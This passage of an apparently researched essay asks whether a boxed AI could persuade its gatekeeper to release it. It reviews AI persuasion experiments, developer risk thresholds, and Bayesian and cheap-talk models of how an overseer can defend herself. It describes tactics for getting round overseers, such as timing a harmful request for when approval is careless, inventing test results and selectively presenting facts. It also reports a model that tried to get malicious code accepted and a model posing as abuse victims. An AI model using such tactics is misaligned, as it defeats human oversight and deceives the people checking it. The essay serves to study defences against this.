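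The averages don't show that large shifts were more common when the AI argued against a theory. Sixteen percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. So the AI led many people to think a theory might have some truth in it, but it was better at making people drop a theory altogether. That is mildly reassuring if the overseer is right and the AI has to argue for something false. But people who heard the case for a theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and the AI as more collaborative.

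One participant was 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o backed the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation in which the AI corrected the false claims. A person's confidence can evidently move across almost the whole scale in one sitting, but someone who moves so far in both directions probably wasn't strongly committed to either view.

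These results don't show that tailoring the evidence to each person caused the change in belief. The earlier experiment had a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated, which rules out the possibility that merely chatting with an AI weakens belief. The 2026 experiments compared arguments for a theory with arguments against it. None of the experiments had a group that read an equally long, well-informed essay on the same theory. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 35 claims per conversation, including twelve or thirteen substantial, checkable ones, so the number of claims could again explain part of the effect.

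Tailoring an argument to a person's reasons probably helps more when those reasons rest on particular facts. A belief based on what jet fuel can do to steel can be corrected with facts about jet fuel and steel. A view about how much tax the rich should pay is harder to correct this way, which may be why the written explanations helped the AI so little in the British political experiments. Similarly, if a gatekeeper refuses because the AI failed a certain test, the AI could explain the failure, perhaps falsely. But no fact about the test would resolve her objection if she refused because she had no way to tell a safe AI from a dangerous one.

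### Steering people by trial and error

An AI could also find out what works on someone by watching how they respond to each attempt, without knowing why it works. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that does this in simple games. They trained a neural network to imitate how people learn from rewards, then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network before trying it on real people.

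In one game, the participant repeatedly chose between two options, either of which might give a reward. The adversary decided which would give a reward, and tried to make the participant favour one option, the target. It had to assign the same number of rewards to each option, so it could not simply put more on the target. Instead, it put rewards on the other option when the participant was unlikely to choose it, and those rewards went uncollected. People chose the target about 70 percent of the time.

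This experiment was very different from an argument. The adversary never said anything, and participants had no reason to prefer one option, let alone a duty to reject one. The adversary also got immediate feedback on every choice, while an AI that talks to a gatekeeper about release might get one answer in two hours. We can't tell from this experiment whether an AI could find, by trial and error, the words to change a firm refusal.

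An AI could learn from the decisions of an overseer who clicks "approve" or "reject" two hundred times a day. It might notice, for example, that she checks carefully after finding a mistake and relaxes after twenty harmless requests. It could then put a harmful request twenty-first, when she is least likely to read it, and might get it approved without having to persuade her.

Training on an imitation of people matters more for argument, because it would let an AI make its mistakes in private. Moore and colleagues tried to build such an imitation for conversation. Their simulated listener tracks several connected beliefs, so if its belief that short videos damage attention grows stronger, so does its belief that social media make people stupid. An AI judge scored its behaviour at 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model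 playing the listener.

The ordinary model was also too easy to persuade, since even a naive persuader shifted its opinion. A persuader that practised on it would learn tricks that fail on people. The better imitation still only represents people in general. Another AI judged that it seems human, but that is weak evidence that it would respond to a new argument as a person would. To practise for one gatekeeper, an AI would need an imitation of her specifically, accurate enough that arguments that persuaded it would also persuade her.

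### What a superintelligence might add

Current models adapt their wording to the listener much more than their persuasive techniques. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users who replied in fifteen styles, including venting, arguing back and telling anecdotes. The models used much the same mix of techniques whatever the style, and appeals to logic were by far the most common. They offered more encouragement to users who were upset, but the mix depended more on the subject of the conversation than on the user's style. The users were simulated, and the main results come from models that weren't instructed to persuade, so a model that was trying hard to persuade might adapt more.

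The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that adapting arguments during a conversation might not work so well. One of the eight instructions, which should have been the most adaptive, described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them as the conversation went on. It was less persuasive than the instruction to simply provide facts. Either people respond to much the same things, or the models were bad at choosing the right strategy for each person.

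A superintelligence would by definition be better at that judgement than any human. If facts failed to persuade a gatekeeper, it could notice that she was worried about looking foolish in front of her colleagues and change its approach. The models in these experiments barely had this skill, so the results can't put a limit on its value. But if people all respond to much the same arguments, even perfect judgement of character would add little.

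No one has tested adaptive argument on a decision like the gatekeeper's either. In the nearest case, one group of 106 people in the study by Moore and colleagues each brought a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The AI argued against the way they were leaning and shifted their opinions significantly more than an unrelated conversation did. The decisions had real consequences, but the participants were still making up their minds, and the study again measured their opinions with a rating scale.

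There is good evidence that present AI systems persuade people more through conversation than through a short text, but much weaker evidence that live answers to objections cause the difference. In the British experiments, a gatekeeper who limited the AI to a single 200-word message would have cut its immediate effect by about a third, and some of that reduction would have come from the word limit.

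A ban on replies might protect an overseer less against a superintelligence. An arguer that adapts to her objections normally has to hear them first, but an AI that could predict them would answer them in its first message. That fixed text could then have most of the persuasive effect of a conversation. No one knows whether any AI could predict one person that well, and the ban would still stop it from correcting a wrong guess.

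## How far AI persuaders exceed skilled humans, and whether the lead can grow

No human persuader can predict one listener that accurately, so an AI that could would have a new skill. Current AI persuades better than skilled humans simply because it writes far more in the same time. Whether a gatekeeper should fear a much larger lead depends partly on how much more persuasive an AI can become just by writing more.

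### AI against skilled persuaders

In their 2026 study comparing AI with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about fourteen minutes, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

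The researchers made an unusual effort to recruit humans who could win. They held a persuasion tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the ten issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. Finally, they hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

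| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points. Their makers have since released more capable models.

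No individual human was more persuasive than the AI. The best of them, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Persuaders in the same group differed surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Either the choice of argument matters little to listeners like these, or the same obstacle limited all the humans.

Among people who began by opposing the position, as a gatekeeper would, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Many of those who switched presumably started just below the midpoint of the scale, so a small shift was enough. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An expert overseer might therefore have a little more protection than a novice, although these people were judging public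 policy rather than the persuader's own safety.

The experiment's rules held the humans back by barring them from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers wanted to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but the rules also stopped debaters from using paragraphs they had prepared. The humans also had to persuade strangers by text. A canvasser on a doorstep or a longtime colleague of the listener might do better.

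In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation of about ten minutes and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 percent. This lead of 14.7 points replaces the 10.8 points that Clark reported from an earlier version of the paper.

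Most of that lead came from people who would have given something anyway. The AI increased the share of people who donated at all by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, while donors who had talked to the AI gave about 13p more each. A gatekeeper's choice is more like deciding whether to give than deciding how much. The sums were also tiny compared with those in the firm's real campaigns for the charity, which raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each.

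In September 2026, the researchers asked participants to rate the policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This left the AI only 1.5 points ahead. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, and found that neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

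The small effect that remained months later suggests that at least some of the original effect was real persuasion. Participants who had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so.

### Why the lead disappeared at human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

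Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The researchers made it write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, roughly as the debaters did. This cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, to about the same level as the coached debaters'. The estimated difference was zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points.

The researchers think the AI normally wins by making more factual claims in a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 under the limits. The number of claims also predicted persuasive effect across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, accounting for 89 percent of the variation between them. Listeners' ratings fit this account too. With the limits on, their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how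 well it understood them fell by only about 7.

But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Groups that made more claims also wrote more words, and the limits changed length and speed together. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a long reply that appears within a second persuades partly because the reader has no time to think of objections. They would have expected opinions formed that way to fade faster than those formed in slower conversations with humans, but they did not see that.

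One comparison in the study's own data fits the claim account badly. The coached debaters made 54 percent more claims, an increase of 1.6 per conversation, which means they went from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made twelve claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Evidently, either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they also persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't capture. The AI also took more turns, 6.4 per conversation to the debaters' 4.7, so it wrote more words in total. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions were as persuasive as those who had relied on facts.

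Even if the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell which of several possible reasons explains why. Each claim might add a little weight, a long list might simply look like a strong case, or one claim might happen to persuade a particular listener while the other 36 have no effect.

If each claim adds to the persuasive effect, or if people respond to the length of the list, limiting how much the gatekeeper reads would limit a superintelligence's influence. If only one claim matters and the AI could tell which, it could get the whole effect with a single sentence, and a word limit would barely reduce its influence.

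### How far volume could go

A rough estimate of how much the AI could gain by making more claims assumes that each doubling in their number adds the same number of points. The AI gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37, which is log₂(37/12), or about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.6 points.

The assumption of diminishing returns is reasonable. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, but the AI gained only 4.2.

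The AI can produce almost unlimited claims, but the gatekeeper has to read them. At full speed, the AI wrote about 294 words in each of 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. A gatekeeper who reads 240 words a minute, a normal adult pace, would need eight of the fourteen minutes to read that much. If she read for all fourteen minutes and never replied, she could read about 3,400 words. That increase over 1,900 words is 0.8 of a doubling, which would add about 2 points.

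The AI could also make more claims per word. The slowed version made about one claim every 29 words, and the full-speed version about one every 52. If the full-speed version matched the slowed version's rate, that would add another 0.8 of a doubling, or about 2 points. A fourteen-minute conversation might then move people by about 18 points instead of 14.

Longer conversations help the AI only modestly. In two hours, the minimum length of an AI-box game, a gatekeeper could read about fifteen times as many words as the AI wrote in a typical conversation. That is nearly four doublings, which would add 10 points to the original 14-point shift. If she started at 10 points of agreement out of 100, she would end at about 34, still opposed.

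To get her to 60, the AI would need 36 points more than it gets from a typical conversation. The number of claims would have to double nearly fourteen times, to more than half a million. Reading them at the original rate would take her about two thousand hours, or a full working year, and she would have to find every claim as fresh as the first.

These figures don't deserve much trust, because the slope comes from one comparison between two versions of the same AI, and half a million claims is far beyond the range of the data. If anything, the slope overstates how much an AI gains by making more claims. The coached debaters made about an eighth as many claims as the full-speed AI and trailed it by 4.1 points, which implies only about 1.4 points per doubling of claims. The slope would have to be several times steeper for an AI to take control of a typical listener by saying more.

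A much larger lead would therefore have to come from choosing better arguments. The debaters' results are slight evidence of how much that could add. The debaters matched the slowed AI with well under half as many claims, a difference of about 1.4 doublings. An AI that made 37 claims and used them as well as the debaters did might gain another 3 or 4 points. That would nearly double its lead over them, even though it would only be choosing arguments as well as they do.

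These data can't show how much an AI could gain by choosing arguments better than any human. The researchers told every model to argue by supplying information, so they did not test how well it could read a listener and pick an approach. The small differences between human persuaders suggest that choosing well matters little. But all the humans typed slowly, and someone who can make only three or four points has little chance to show skill in choosing them.

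In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI is reasonably likely to become much more persuasive than the best humans soon. Linch would count an AI as superhuman if it were meaningfully better, in several important ways, than people such as Bill Clinton in politics or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Linch does not expect hypnosis or impossibly good arguments. Such an AI could still fail with most gatekeepers, since Clinton would presumably fail with most of them too. Linch has come to think it somewhat less likely that such persuasion will arrive before AI has fully automated AI research.

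### Opinions and actions

The extrapolation has another weakness. It predicts agreement on a 100-point scale, whereas a gatekeeper has to do something.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which an AI spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive campaign emails. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

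The second experiment compared eight strategies. In one, the AI gave people facts about the issue, which had been the best strategy in the 2025 experiments. In another, it got them to plan when, where and how they would act. In a third, it led them through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge. In the last, the AI received descriptions of all the others and could choose among them during the conversation.

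All eight instructions increased signing. Using facts about the issue, which did the most to change opinions, had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points, compared with 20.6 for escalating commitments, 21.2 for planning and 23.7 for letting the model choose its approach. That last instruction produced the most signatures by a small margin, but a similar one in the 2025 experiments had changed opinions less than facts alone.

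Hackenburg and colleagues detected no link between how far each version of the AI persuader changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. They conclude that research on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour.

That conclusion is stronger than the correlations can support. The second correlation is based on only eight strategies, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Those strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. What people said they had learned is better evidence. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more, with correlations above 0.8, but did not get more signatures.

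The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This means the AI was good at getting people to act on views they already held.

This is reassuring about a gatekeeper who firmly believes the AI should stay in its box, because she holds no view in favor of release for the AI to build on. An engineer who privately thinks the safety tests are excessive, but has never acted on that view, may be more vulnerable. The AI would not have to change his mind, and seven minutes might be enough to get him to skip a test. An employer that screened overseers for firmness in argument could easily miss him.

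Signing a petition also takes almost no effort, and people haven't promised to refuse. The AI had instructions to hide its aim, which would not help with a gatekeeper who already knows it.

### Outside the laboratory

Several writers have looked for signs that AI is changing minds outside experiments and found few, though it should be doing so by now if it can out-persuade champion debaters.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but limited, because AI doesn't make it cheaper to get people's attention.

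*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending and lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters. Of the voters it texted, 1.7 percent replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those who replied, or about two or three in every thousand voters texted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

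Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five, none of which reached many real people. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He calls laboratory experiments, by contrast, "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source.

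His evidence about attention is better than his evidence about persuasive power. An AI-generated advertisement, like any other, can't reply to the people who see it. The election result doesn't show what effect the advertisements had, because the Republicans might have lost by more without them. The chatbot figures show that few people will talk to a political chatbot that texts them, but not whether those who did changed their opinions.

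An overseer's job is to read what the AI writes, so the AI already has the attention that a campaign has to pay for. The other differences Tadepalli lists could still protect her. She may hold her view firmly, and she should not treat a boxed AI as a trusted source. Election results can't show how much of the gap between persuasion in the laboratory and in the world comes from obstacles that don't apply to her, and how much comes from defences she may have.

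An AI can get around the attention problem by approaching someone whose job includes reading what it sends. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model in one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers have to read contributions to decide which to accept.

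Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, had earlier rated present AI's overall persuasiveness somewhere between that of the median human and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. This rating covers much more than arguing by text, including building relationships and spreading ideologies. Linch admits to basing it more on a general impression of how little the world has changed than on the experiments. In December, Linch separately rated AI between professionals and the best humans in short laboratory conversations.

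One piece of Linch's evidence, the rate of AI adoption, avoids the problem of unwilling audiences. If AI were as good as professionals at most persuasion work, industries that depend on persuasion should be adopting it as fast as software companies have. People in those industries seem to use it about as much as other office workers do. But firms may be slow for other reasons, such as fear of embarrassing themselves in front of customers.

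Experiments may also understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers have to act ethically. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that its model GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views. The model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers there. Researchers in Zurich then secretly had the same model post on the real forum, and by Linch's account it ranked at about the 98th percentile for actually changing minds. To persuade people, it posed in different comments as a rape victim and as a counsellor for abuse victims.

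The two percentiles come from different judges and different sets of human rivals, so we can't attribute the whole difference to lying. These particular lies would not help a boxed AI, because the gatekeeper knows the AI has never been anyone's victim. But it could invent test results or a conversation with the gatekeeper's manager. No ethics board would approve an experiment that let an AI tell such lies to real safety staff about a decision that mattered.

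These replies establish that the low real-world impact of AI persuasion is weak evidence about a single overseer who has to listen, but they don't show that the AI would persuade her. The best evidence on that question still comes from laboratory studies, where the AI has a real but modest lead over skilled humans that mostly disappears within a year.

### How developers rate the risk

Developers have begun to treat persuasion as a capability to measure before release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety rules, alongside those for weapons and cyber attacks. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company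 also sets lower alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach the main threshold before the next full assessment.

The expert study alone would not put a model over that threshold. The shifts were substantial, but the stakes were low and the effects mostly faded. The definition also covers change "over the course of interactions", which could include months of trusted advice, and no experiment has tested that. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

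Google DeepMind (2026) measures how well its models manipulate people and how often they try. It records participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns each participant to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards it measures their attitudes again and gives them a chance to act. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation separately, including through tests by outsiders. The report evaluates safeguards against cyber attacks and weapons in detail, but has no matching section on safeguards against manipulation.

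How often a model tries to persuade can vary a lot between companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The study tested whether models obey a user with bad aims, so it doesn't show what a model would do for its own ends.

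An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability. That matters more for manipulation than for most risks, because there is no agreed test and the assessors can decide what "substantially" means.

The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning a person using the model to manipulate others. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public, but this rule doesn't cover use inside the company, where many of the model's overseers work. A separate threshold, for models that might undermine human control, does cover high-risk internal use. It depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. Persuading an overseer might count as getting around oversight,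 but the definition doesn't mention persuasion.

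## Whether a warned gatekeeper can protect herself

Most people in the persuasion experiments had no reason to be suspicious beforehand. A gatekeeper knows from the start that the AI is trying to get out, and she has time to prepare. How well this protects her depends on how she uses the warning. The easiest case to analyse is a gatekeeper who never makes reasoning mistakes.

### A perfect reasoner

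Before the AI says anything, the gatekeeper gives some probability to its being safe, called her prior. Her probability after seeing some evidence is her posterior. By Bayes' rule, her posterior odds equal her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A prior of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7. If safe AIs pass a certain test twice as often as dangerous ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her odds to 6 to 7, or about 46 percent.

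She also needs a threshold, the probability of safety at which she would open the box. If releasing a dangerous AI would do nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, she should wait until she is 90 percent sure the AI is safe.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* whether a persuader can gain anything from such a reasoner when she knows exactly what he is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results.

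If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can double that with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. It then points to guilt for 60 defendants, half of them innocent. The judge knows how he designed it, works out that each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts them all.

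The same arithmetic limits a boxed AI. The gatekeeper starts with a prior p and releases the AI only if her posterior reaches a higher threshold t. If she reasons perfectly, her posteriors must average out to her prior, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. If she releases the AI with probability r, those cases alone contribute at least r × t to the average, so r × t can't exceed p. The AI's chance of release is therefore at most p/t.

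With a prior of 30 percent, the limit works out as follows.

| How sure of safety she must be | Most AIs that could get out, per 100 | Dangerous AIs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 99% | 30 | fewer than 1 |

A persuader reaches the limit with evidence that clears every safe AI and as many dangerous ones as the gatekeeper will tolerate. At a threshold of 90 percent, this evidence clears one in 21 dangerous AIs. The formula for the limit does not include the AI's intelligence, so a superintelligence could do no better against this gatekeeper than a competent lawyer.

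Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader chooses his investigation openly, before he knows the result, and can't distort or hide what it finds. They think this is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A gatekeeper could come close to these conditions by making the AI propose a safety test in writing and having staff run it and report the result, whatever it is. She would do even better by choosing the test herself, since the AI would choose one that some dangerous AIs pass.

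An AI that makes no commitment can't beat the limit either, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same listener. But in all these models the listener knows how the persuader would behave in every possible case, including how a dangerous AI would pick its evidence, and no human knows that about a superintelligence. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* applies the model to persuasive AI, and one objection in the discussion there is that in most cases nobody could even list the possible states of the world.

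### Talk that costs nothing

A boxed AI mostly offers conversation, which nobody registers in advance. Economists call a message cheap talk when the listener can't verify it and the speaker can lie without a direct penalty (Kartik, 2009, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), describes a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both.

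If the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, the receiver should ignore the message. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, states this result for games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Once both sides have adjusted to each other's strategy, they end up as well off as if the message had carried no information.

A boxed AI's assurances, however moving, give the gatekeeper no evidence about whether it is safe, even if its interests aren't opposed to hers. A safe AI that wanted to get out would offer the same assurances as a dangerous one, so their likelihood ratio is one.

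This applies only to statements she can't check, not to a proof of safety that she can verify line by line. In some cases between these two, the AI can withhold facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because staff can look up anything it cites. She can then protect herself by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out, but only if she knows that something is missing. For example, if she knows that a complete test log exists and the AI could show it to her but shows her only half, she should treat the other half as bad news.

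Talk can also be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender then reveals only which range the truth falls in. Suppose the AI also helps to run a power station, and reports faults whose seriousness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It always wants the gatekeeper to respond as if a fault were 10 points worse than it is. If she believed its figures, it would add 10 to each, and if she subtracted 10, it would add 20.

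The AI can credibly tell her at most whether a fault is above or below 30. She would respond to "below" as if the fault were a 15, the average of that range, and to "above" as if it were a 65. For a fault of exactly 30, the AI wants her to respond as if it were a 40, halfway between those two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If the AI wanted her to overrate every fault by 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative.

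### How a real listener goes wrong

A real gatekeeper may know all this and still give the AI's claims slightly too much weight. Suppose her prior is 30 percent and her threshold is 90 percent. To move from odds of 3 to 7 to odds of 9 to 1, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 21. The AI tells her one favourable fact after another. She treats each as slightly informative, with a ratio of 1.1, but the correct ratio is exactly 1 because of how the AI selected the facts.

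Twelve such claims multiply her odds by 1.1¹², or about 3.1, and take her to 57 percent. Thirty-seven multiply them by 34 and take her to 94 percent, so she opens the box. She crosses her threshold at the thirty-second claim, without having made any single mistake large enough to notice. In the experiments with elite debaters, AI made about 12 checkable claims at human speed and about 37 at full speed.

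A true fact can be worthless as evidence if the AI chose which facts to present. Suppose there are a hundred independent facts about an AI's training and behaviour, each favourable for 55 percent of safe AIs and 50 percent of dangerous ones. If the gatekeeper picked one at random and it was favourable, it would give a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of safety. But a safe AI has about 55 favourable facts to choose from and a dangerous one has about 50, so if the AI does the choosing, either kind can easily present 37.

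If she insisted on seeing all hundred and gave the unfavourable ones their proper weight of 0.9, a typical safe AI would raise her probability from 30 percent to 41 percent, and a typical dangerous one would lower it to 21 percent. The full set is weak evidence, although the selected list looked overwhelming.

Real listeners seem much less credulous than the woman in the claim-counting example, which is only an illustration. AI that made 37 claims moved people by about 13 points on a scale of agreement, whereas she moved 64 points. If we treat agreement as a probability, which is only roughly right, a rise from 30 to 43 percent means that each claim multiplied people's odds by about 1.015. At that rate, the AI would need about 200 claims to bring them to 90 percent. It would probably need far more, because later claims seem to add less than earlier ones.

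### Refusing to be convinced

A gatekeeper who can't do these sums during a conversation might be wiser not to weigh the arguments at all. Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, and the rebuttals to those, and each seemed obviously right in turn. He then read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge claims about ancient history by how convincing he found them, and decided to believe the professors.

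His reasoning is Bayesian. If a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, convincingness has a likelihood ratio of one, and he should "ignore it and stick with my prior." Current AI already comes close to meeting that condition on conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues had several leading models argue for or against them and found no consistent advantage for the true side. A superintelligence would presumably be at least as good at making a false case sound true.

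A law student who read the essay had found the arguments for compulsory sterilisation very convincing while researching the history of eugenics. The US Supreme Court was also convinced, and upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* with a single dissent. The dissenter, Pierce Butler, who the student thinks was wrong about everything else, gave no reasons. He may have had an excellent argument that he didn't share, or he may have been right only because he refused to be persuaded.

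A listener loses little by refusing to hear a persuader who controls the evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge who listens to the prosecutor gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. If she refused to hear him and acquitted everyone, she would also get 70 right. Similarly, a gatekeeper who ignores an AI that has chosen all its own evidence loses nothing on average. She does lose something if she also ignores evidence the AI didn't choose, such as the results of tests her colleagues designed.

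Ignoring a boxed AI does more harm when it is also an adviser, because some of its warnings will be true, like the one about the infrastructure bill that the politician ignored. But a gatekeeper doesn't need one rule for everything the AI says. Suppose it warns her that a valve is failing. If an inspection costs £1,000 and a burst valve would cost £1 million, she should send someone to look when the chance of a fault is above one in a thousand, even if she thinks the AI is probably lying. Her threshold for opening the box is 90 percent because a mistake there would be so much worse.

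An AI could abuse this by raising so many alarms that the inspections became a burden, or by using an alarm to send an engineer to a particular place. Still, if someone else can check a warning, acting on it is very different from taking the AI's word.

### Whether resolve can be argued away

If the gatekeeper has decided that no argument will make her open the box, the AI can argue about that decision instead of its own safety. It might say that she made her rule before anyone knew about the epidemic now killing thousands of people a day, and that she would have wanted an exception had she known.

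The principle behind her refusal covers this argument too, because a dangerous AI would also look for a reason why today was special, and a superintelligence could find one on most days. But she has to remember this while a much cleverer AI explains why the principle doesn't apply. The principle is itself only an argument, and it rightly makes an exception for proofs she can check. If an AI could persuade her that she understood a proof when she didn't, it would not need to weaken her resolve.

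The AI-box games suggest that resolve alone is unreliable, since some gatekeepers who had been sure they would refuse let the AI out. The rules let a gatekeeper refuse without giving a reason, so those who lost could have won by continuing to refuse, but they no longer wanted to.

A precommitment is stronger than a resolution because it removes an option in advance. The gatekeeper could ask for a lock that opens only a month after her last conversation with the AI. In the 2025 British experiments, the effect of conversation with GPT-4o had fallen by nearly two-thirds after a month. Yudkowsky's rules forbid this kind of delay, but a real laboratory could require it.

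A lock that nobody can override would make a safe AI with a cure for the epidemic wait a month while people die. If someone can override it, the AI has another person to persuade, and may be able to get the gatekeeper to put them in touch. The delay also doesn't help if the AI has no need to leave the box because the gatekeeper carries out its suggestions.

### What warnings do

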